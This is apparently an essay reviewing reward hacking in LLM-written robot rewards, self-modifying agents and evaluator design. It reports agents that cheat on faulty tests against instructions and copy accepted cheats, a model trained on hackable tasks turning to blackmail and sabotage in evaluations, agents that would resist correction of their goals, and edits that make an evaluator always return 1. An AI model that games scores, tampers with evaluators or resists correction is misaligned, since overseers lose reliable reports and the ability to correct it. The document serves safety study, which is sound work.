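| Layer | What it favours | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy training | Behaviour that earns reward | The robot collects reward without doing the task |
| Reward search | Rewards whose policies score well | A reward wins through a gap in the evaluator |
| Model acting as judge | Rewards whose results the model rates highly | The reward writer produces behaviour that only looks right |
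| Improver | Procedures whose rewards score well | A habit that exploits the score becomes part of the procedure |

Policy training is the only layer that optimises for the reward function itself. The other layers optimise for the evaluator's score, or for a model's rating used in its place, so the same measure can fail at each of them.

Suppose one generated reward in 100 exploits a gap in the score, and the exploit scores higher than any legitimate solution. A single round of 16 rewards has a 15% chance of containing such an exploit. The chance is 55% for a Eureka search of 80 rewards and 99.8% for the roughly 600 policies of a DGM-H run. Retraining the winner doesn't help, because the exploit works every time.

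A fixed procedure does not carry an exploit from one task to the next, but an agent that improves its procedure can write the exploit into the prompt. An exploit that used to appear in one reward out of 100 might then appear in half of them.

The calculation assumes that the score has a flaw that some available reward function can exploit. If the score is accurate, more selection finds better reward functions. The two cases can look alike for a while. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

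### Policies that exploit the reward

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent exploited a generated reward by walking in circles to collect 0.02 per step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, says that every added shaping term gives the policy something else to exploit. That is true of bonuses, but a penalty can also remove an exploit, so a longer reward function isn't necessarily easier to exploit.

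A student project at Stanford looked for this problem in simulated robot arms. GPT-4o wrote rewards for two tasks, which were picking up and placing an object and sliding an object to a target. Its first reward for sliding was the negative distance to the target minus a small penalty for large actions, with no bonus for reaching the target. The arm succeeded 14% of the time, and the correlation between reward and success was only 0.28. A Eureka-style search raised success to 64% and the correlation to 0.87. The search repaired a bad reward, as one would expect when it is given measurements of how well the robot is really doing.

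The students found less hacking than they had expected, but clearer evidence that success can rise while safety falls. On the pick-and-place task, they added a penalty for straying too far from a policy trained on success alone. Success rose from 52% to 93%, but the share of abrupt changes in action rose from 24% to 58%, so a search that ranked policies by success would have picked the policy with more abrupt changes.

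This was a coursework project that measured no contact forces. It appears to have used only one training run per condition, so some of these differences may be due to chance. I would not rely on their exact sizes.

### Searches that exploit the evaluator

The humanoid that threw its package met the benchmark's criterion for delivery. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes worse cases. In one Assistax task, a robot arm scratches a patient's itch. A policy trained on a generated reward scored well on the benchmark's built-in reward, even though at one point it pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms. The policy did poorly on Assistax's separate measure of what patients would prefer.

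The researchers scripted two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, to test whether the high-scoring humanoids that raters judged unnatural were an oddity of reinforcement learning. The scripted movements earned comparable rewards, so the fault lies in the measure, and a better search would be more likely to find it.

### Reward writers that please a judge

Replacing the score with a model's judgement creates the same problem with the judge. This can happen without any change to the reward writer's weights, because the feedback in its prompt is enough to steer it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which one language model repeatedly revised its output to suit a second model that judged it, and the judge's score kept rising while the true quality fell.

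That experiment involved no robots. The closest robot evidence is Lee and colleagues' comparison on HumanoidBench, where judge-guided rewards got higher alignment ratings than Eureka's but a lower success rate. The humanoids could have learned to look right to a model, or they could equally have been following the instructions more faithfully and succeeding less often as a result. The published averages don't separate these two explanations.

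A judge can also be wrong without anyone exploiting it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the vision-language model scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. People noticed this and re-rendered the clips.

### Improvers that keep the habit

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which a self-modifying coding agent got a perfect score on a measure without solving the problem the measure stood for.

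Optimising for a score can also distort reward design in a less obvious way. DGM-H's walking score depends on errors in speed, so making robots move smoothly does not directly improve a reward-writing procedure's score. If a later edit dropped the smoothness penalties from the best evolved prompt and the speed score rose slightly, selection would favour that edit.

A habit could also spread through the records that agents read. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. Vaid forbade the agents to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

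Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass the test.

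DGM-H has a similar record. Its meta agents can read earlier agents' code and results, a high score works much like an "accepted" label, and the archive keeps low scorers too. But there is reason to expect a weaker effect. When Vaid's agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, which resemble a hyperagent's memory file, the figures were 39% and 32%. However, a hyperagent also inherits its parent's code, so it can receive a trick built into that code without having to copy it.

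The result also depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid didn't test Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which did the editing in the robot experiment.

### When the model itself learns to hack

DGM-H keeps the language model's weights fixed, so a bad habit can exist only in the code and prompts around the model. Training the model itself on a hackable score carries a further risk, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained a language model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks and tested it at intervals for other kinds of misbehaviour. The tests included ordinary questions, scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or leak data, and a realistic programming job that it could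 sabotage.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that misbehaviour increased on all the tests at about the time the model began to hack its coding tasks. They defined this point as more than 2% successful hacks in a training step. Two released models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed no misbehaviour on the same tests. The researchers had told the model about possible hacks beforehand, so the study is better evidence about what follows from learning to hack than about how often models learn to hack unaided.

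One remedy was a single line in the training prompt telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. MacDiarmid and colleagues think this worked because the model no longer associated hacking with misalignment. The remedy protects the model's wider behaviour but does not stop it from hacking the task, so a robot trained on the resulting reward would perform no better.

The study is relevant to reward design if someone trains a large language model to write rewards for robots and uses the robots' scores as the model's own reward. DERL is closer to this situation than DGM-H is, because it trains its reward generator on policy performance. I know of no test for wider misbehaviour in such a system.

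### Remedies and their evidence

| Remedy | What it can catch | Use with robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out tasks | Tricks that work only on the practice task | Simulated, but not as a test for hacking |
| Several measures | Harm that the main score leaves out | Simulated |
| Safety terms | Harm that someone thought of in advance | Simulated, and on a real robot in DrEureka |
| Video review | Faults that a camera can show | Simulated |
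| Refreshed tests | Tricks fitted to an old test | None |

Zhang and colleagues point out that hiding the test from the agents prevents leaks but doesn't stop them from gaming the practice score. A held-out task would expose a trick that works only for walking, but not a habit that neither task penalises, such as ignoring how hard the feet hit the ground.

A second measure revealed both the 3-kilonewton scratch and the Stanford arm's rougher movements. These measures were used only to evaluate finished policies. If a search starts to select on one, it becomes a target too, though an exploit would then have to score well on both measures, which should be harder. Combining imperfect rewards can also hurt performance. When the Stanford students trained on the lowest of three generated rewards at each moment, pick-and-place success fell from 52% to 4%.

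**Safety terms.** The students also subtracted penalties from the generated reward:

safe reward = generated reward − λ Σ max(0, vᵢ − τᵢ)²,

where vᵢ is a quantity such as the size of an action, τᵢ is the limit for it, and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, sliding success barely changed (64% to 62%), while the share of oversized actions fell from 12% to 3%. On pick-and-place, the same setting cut success to 3%, and oversized actions became more common, not less. A penalty that suits one task can ruin another, so a procedure that adds the same one everywhere is not a general solution.

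Stating the concern in the reward writer's prompt takes less work, and DrEureka did this before its tests on a real robot. In grid worlds, Wang and colleagues gave the reward writer, for its first attempt, a full description of the interface and the same list of common mistakes that guides later repairs. After correction for multiple tests, none of six comparisons then showed a reliable advantage for making those repairs.

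People are good at spotting on video when a humanoid moves absurdly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, 70 of 73 ratings of how natural the humanoids looked were zero. The raters were highly confident in all 73, but in only 47% of their ratings on Assistax, where much depends on contact. The study therefore recommends giving model judges relevant numbers, such as speed, along with the images.

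Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the tests periodically, but they didn't try it. Iacob and colleagues made an obstacle grow as a robot practised, but they did this to teach it to jump, not to catch reward hacking. Vaid suggests marking a coding agent's work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which is also untried.

Vaid tested whether warnings reduce cheating. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheat, 30% cheated after three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record left the cheat unlabelled, but 82% did if it had already marked the cheat as accepted. For a hyperagent, this suggests checking a surprisingly high score before it enters the archive, since a note added afterwards may have little effect.

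## Who decides what counts as success

Whether a high score counts as success depends on what people wanted the score to measure. Suppose the owner of a Go2 robot wants its torso as high as possible so that a camera on its back can see over a fence. The rewards that Zhang and colleagues got from DGM-H would suit this owner badly, because they almost always produce jumping, which lifts the camera for only a fraction of a second. The same rewards would suit an owner who wants the robot to leap onto a ledge.

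In the notation of the reward design problem, let P be a procedure that turns an instruction I into a reward function P(I). A revised procedure P′ is better than P if, on average over held-out tasks,

S(L(E, P′(I)), I) > S(L(E, P(I)), I).

Both sides of the inequality use the score function S. If the owner actually wants what some other function S′ measures, the inequality can reverse under S′. More training runs or a better meta agent won't fix this, because they only make the result under S more certain. A system can therefore improve how it writes rewards only relative to an evaluator, and that improvement is not evidence that the evaluator is right.

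A capable agent needn't take S for granted, though. It could notice that "as high as possible" doesn't specify a duration, and ask for one. It could also check the sources it already has against each other. In Eureka's DoorOpenInward task, a language model that reads both the description and the success formula can spot without help that they contradict each other.

But the contradiction doesn't show which of the two is wrong. To find out, the agent needs other evidence, such as the task's name or an answer from the designer, and a reason to trust that evidence more than the description. So the evaluator can come from a conversation or a set of examples instead of a fixed formula, but people still have to supply some evidence of what they want, and some rule has to connect that evidence to their intent.

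### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a rule for inferring what a designer wanted from a written reward function. Designers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind and check that it works in those situations. The robot should therefore treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, not as a complete definition of it.

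Their method assumes that both the written reward and the true one are weighted sums of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of terrain. Let w̃ be the written weights, w* the true ones, and φ̃ the average feature totals when the robot follows w̃ in the training environment. The central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour in that environment:

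P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

The number β sets how competent the robot assumes the designer to be. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true reward:

P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer could have written. Without it, a candidate could look likely just by scoring everything highly.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers dirt paths to grass, but never considers that the robot might meet lava. Here is a small version with invented numbers. In the training garden, the robot can take 6 steps on dirt or 4 steps on grass. The designer writes a reward that sends it along the dirt, when the only alternative was a reward that sends it across the grass. With β = 1, and four candidates that start out equally likely, the robot would conclude:

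| Points per step on dirt, grass, lava | Dirt route | Grass route | Chance of writing this reward | Probability afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1, −3, 0 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 32% |
| −1, −3, −10 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 32% |
| −1, −3, +10 | −6 | −12 | 0.998 | 32% |
| −1, −1, 0 | −6 | −4 | 0.119 | 4% |

The written reward is strong evidence that the designer dislikes grass. But it is no evidence about the designer's view of lava, even if it explicitly gives lava a 0, because the first three candidates would all have led to the same behaviour in a garden without lava.

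The robot enters a new garden, where it can take 2 steps on dirt and 2 on lava, or make a detour of 7 steps on dirt. If it takes the written reward literally, lava scores 0, so it crosses the lava for −2 points instead of taking the detour for −7. Averaging over the candidates gives the same decision, because the +10 and −10 for lava cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible candidate. Under that candidate, the lava route scores −22 and the detour −7, so the robot takes the detour.

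They tested the method in a grid world. In the hardest versions, the robot received 50 sensor numbers for each square, none of which labelled lava, and the designer's reward accounted only for dirt, grass and the target. The cautious robot still entered lava less often than the literal one. Both did worse when a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains processed the readings first. It sometimes labelled lava as the target, which left the cautious robot with no sign that the square was unfamiliar.

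Caution can also lose points. If the unfamiliar terrain is worth +10 a step, the robot loses 25 points by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the method to be more useful for asking follow-up questions than for making the robot cautious, and the example supports this. A truthful answer about the terrain, with no penalty for asking, would raise the expected total from −7 to 2.8. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes this approach, in which the system infers what it can and then asks the user about the states that remain most uncertain. A second reward, written for a second environment, can also provide evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines several such rewards, and one written for a garden with lava could distinguish between the first three candidates.

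### What the inference takes for granted

Inverse reward design works only if the candidate rewards include the true reward or something close to it. If the robot describes terrain only by its colour values, there may be no weighted sum of those values that matches what the designer wants. The robot will then be confident in a set of candidates that are all wrong.

The method also works only if designers' rewards do well in the situation they tested, though designers may overlook new ones. It suits the experts in Booth and colleagues' study whose rewards failed only in the hard layout, but would produce false conclusions when applied to the 17% whose rewards failed even in the easy one.

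In Eureka and DGM-H, a language model writes the reward, so a missing term for lava is evidence about how the model read its prompt, and only indirectly about what a person wanted. The evidence from people is in the instruction, the success formula and any corrections. A system could apply the same inference to the success formula, treating "spout within 0.05 of the bucket" in the kettle task as a clue that whoever chose it probably had ordinary pouring in mind. However, an improver that could also edit the candidates or β could raise its scores by changing its estimate of what people want.

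### When an agent would keep its own utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked what an ideal agent would do if it could rewrite its own standard of success. The standard is a utility function, which gives each moment a value between 0 and 1. At every step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function that it will have next. The outcome depends on how the agent values the future:

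- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its current function, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes.
- A realistic agent uses its current function and predicts correctly how its changed self will act.

Suppose an agent earns 0.4 per step by its current function, with a discount factor of 0.9. It can switch to a function that always returns 1. After the switch all actions look equally good to it, and by the old function it would earn only 0.1 per step. The three agents value the options as follows:

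| Agent | Keep the function | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 4 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 4 | 4 |
| Realistic | 4 | 1.3 |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. No plan can beat a utility of 1 at every step, so switching is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. An ignorant agent is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent makes only harmless changes. If its current policy is optimal by its original utility function, a successor that acts worse in any situation it might meet would lower the expected total utility, so the agent won't choose it.

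The result for realistic agents depends on demanding assumptions. The agent must start with an optimal policy and know what each modification will do. Its utility function and its beliefs about the world must not depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee also covers only situations the agent reaches, and only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess program would not rewrite its goal of winning, but the theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins.

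No existing agent meets these assumptions. The DGM tests its edits because nobody can work out their effects in advance. The theorem also does not establish whether the original function was a good one. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistaken utility function, because the correction is harmful as measured by its current function. If the agent learns what people want by updating its utility function, it may even switch the learning off.

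DGM-H doesn't plan ahead in this way, but selection could have the same effect as hedonistic planning. Suppose each child could edit the evaluator and was then scored by its own version. A child whose evaluator always returns 1 would join an archive of agents that hadn't tampered with theirs and had scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If none of them had children yet, the published selection formula would give that child a 54% chance of becoming the next parent. If the old evaluator scored the child instead, the edit wouldn't raise its score. It therefore matters more which evaluator scores a change than whether the evaluator's code is editable.

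### Should the evaluator be editable?

Zhang and colleagues kept the evaluator fixed for safety and comparability, but they don't see this as the final design. They write that a fully self-referential system should, in principle, be able to modify every part of itself. They name editable evaluation as future work and mention extending this later to the execution environment and eventually the hardware. They also have a practical reason to make evaluation editable, since they suspect that keeping it fixed limits progress.

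Iacob and colleagues' robot experiment changed the practice task but not the evaluator. In another experiment, they let the evaluator change, with one set of agents writing research papers and another set evolving to review them. During each epoch, a single frozen reviewer judges all the writers while the search tests new reviewers on papers with known human acceptance decisions. At the end, a new reviewer takes over only if it scores better on those decisions than the old one. The system then deletes every result that depended on the old reviewer.

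To limit the role of luck, the comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, such as the 5th percentile of the range that the results support. A reviewer that was right in 80 of 100 cases then scores 0.73 and beats one that was right in 9 of 10, which scores 0.64. If every estimate is within η of the true accuracy on the human decisions, a replacement can lower that accuracy by at most 2η.

This arrangement corrected a leniency toward AI-written papers. A reviewer from a search without replacements accepted them at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that their predecessors had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions, though it was less accurate than the lenient one. The judgment that those papers deserved rejection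 came from the researchers rather than from the search.

Zhou and colleagues put more emphasis on protecting the evaluation. In their framework, a robot's improvement procedure may revise its own verifier, the part that decides which updates to keep. But a separate evaluator must judge the revision by comparing the systems that result from using the old and new verifiers. The procedure must not be able to read, train on or modify that evaluator, because a verifier that judged its own changes could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting better. Zhou and colleagues also want people to fix the safety criteria for a new verifier before testing it. The records need protection too, since a log that omits human interventions can make an unsafe robot look safe.

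Hiding the evaluator is not enough if its scores feed back into the system. Zhou and colleagues note that once the scores influence which changes the system proposes or keeps, they no longer count as an untouched final test. Han and colleagues propose a concealed audit that scores frozen candidates and returns no feedback to the updates being assessed.

These positions differ less than they seem to, because the systems that let an evaluator change still check it against something else. *VeriEvolve* (2026) observes this in three recent lines of work, where the check is a benchmark, a formal proof checker, human judgement or data with known answers. The survey *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) gives more examples. JarvisEvo adjusts its judge of edited images to match human scores, and RewardHarness revises its judge after errors in ranking what people prefer. Even *Verify by Doing* (2026),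 whose evaluator evolves without external feedback, keeps the task requirements, permissions and acceptance rules fixed.

For robot rewards, the outside check could be a set of video clips that people have rated. A new success formula would replace the current one only if it agreed better with the ratings. This check might have caught the high-scoring humanoids that human raters found unnatural. It would probably have missed the arm that pressed too hard on a patient, because the raters could not see force, and an evaluator that evolves against a fixed set of judgements has the same gaps as those judgements.

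### Improving together

Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, object to the aim of taking people out of the loop. (Jakob Foerster also worked on hyperagents.) They want AI systems to do research with people at every stage, including choosing goals, building benchmarks, analysing errors and developing the systems' values. They argue that an autonomous system can start from a misspecified goal, and that people who take part in each step have more chances to notice the problem and steer the system.

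They also argue that collaboration will be faster, because people and AI are good at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. This second argument weakens as AI improves. The first doesn't require people to be better researchers than AI, only that the standard for a good result comes from people.

The position paper reports no experiments, but the racing-game study gives it some support, since the drivers raced much more cleanly with a person's comments than with a language model's. That person watched only one driver per round, so helping took little effort. It is less clear that people would stay involved once their comments became the slowest part of the process and made less difference.

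Weston and Foerster's approach would rank at L0, the lowest level on Zhou and colleagues' scale, but the scale measures autonomy, so a low rank is not a criticism. Zhou and colleagues treat permission to operate a physical robot as a separate decision, which people can reserve for themselves without lowering a system's level.

### What people can review

Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems may change faster than people can audit them. Their own runs are already too large to read in full. Self-modification in one run used about 33 million tokens, very roughly 25 million words. A person would need more than 1,600 hours to read that at 250 words a minute, although much of it is the same code repeated.

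Zhang and colleagues log and publish every code diff, a record of which lines changed. The final agent is the original program plus its ancestors' edits, so a reviewer who only wants to approve that agent can skip most of the diffs, which belong to other branches of the archive. In this case, behaviour is also quicker to review than code. A DGM-H run produces about 600 policies, and watching a four-second clip of each would take 40 minutes.

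| Change | What a reviewer can check | What reading may miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice in a prompt | False facts, contradictions, rules that fit only one task | How the model will respond to the wording |
| Code for tools and memory | The diff, and tests of each function | Effects of many edits together |
| Evaluator or selection rule | The diff, and old agents' scores under the new rule | Behaviour that no agent has shown yet |
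| Model weights | Behaviour on tests | Almost everything else |

Short text is the easiest to audit. Yang and Xu limited their robot arm's rules to 2,400 characters, which takes about two minutes to read. When they read the rewrites, they noticed that the method text had drifted towards advice about one arm.

Readable text can still have effects that are hard to predict from reading it. When DGM-H's paper reviewer began to accept nearly everything, the meta agent attributed the problem in its notes to phrases in the reviewer's prompt such as "critical yet fair", which few human reviewers would have flagged. That diagnosis may be wrong, but the acceptance rate made the problem immediately visible. Human reviewers therefore need to see the test results next to each diff.

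The length of an edit is a poor guide to how much attention it needs. A 200-line memory tool may have little effect, but a single line can make the evaluator always return 1. DGM-H can block that edit automatically by restoring the original evaluation files. If the evaluator is allowed to change, people could approve each replacement. In Iacob and colleagues' design, replacements happen only between epochs, so there are few to review even when the agents change constantly.
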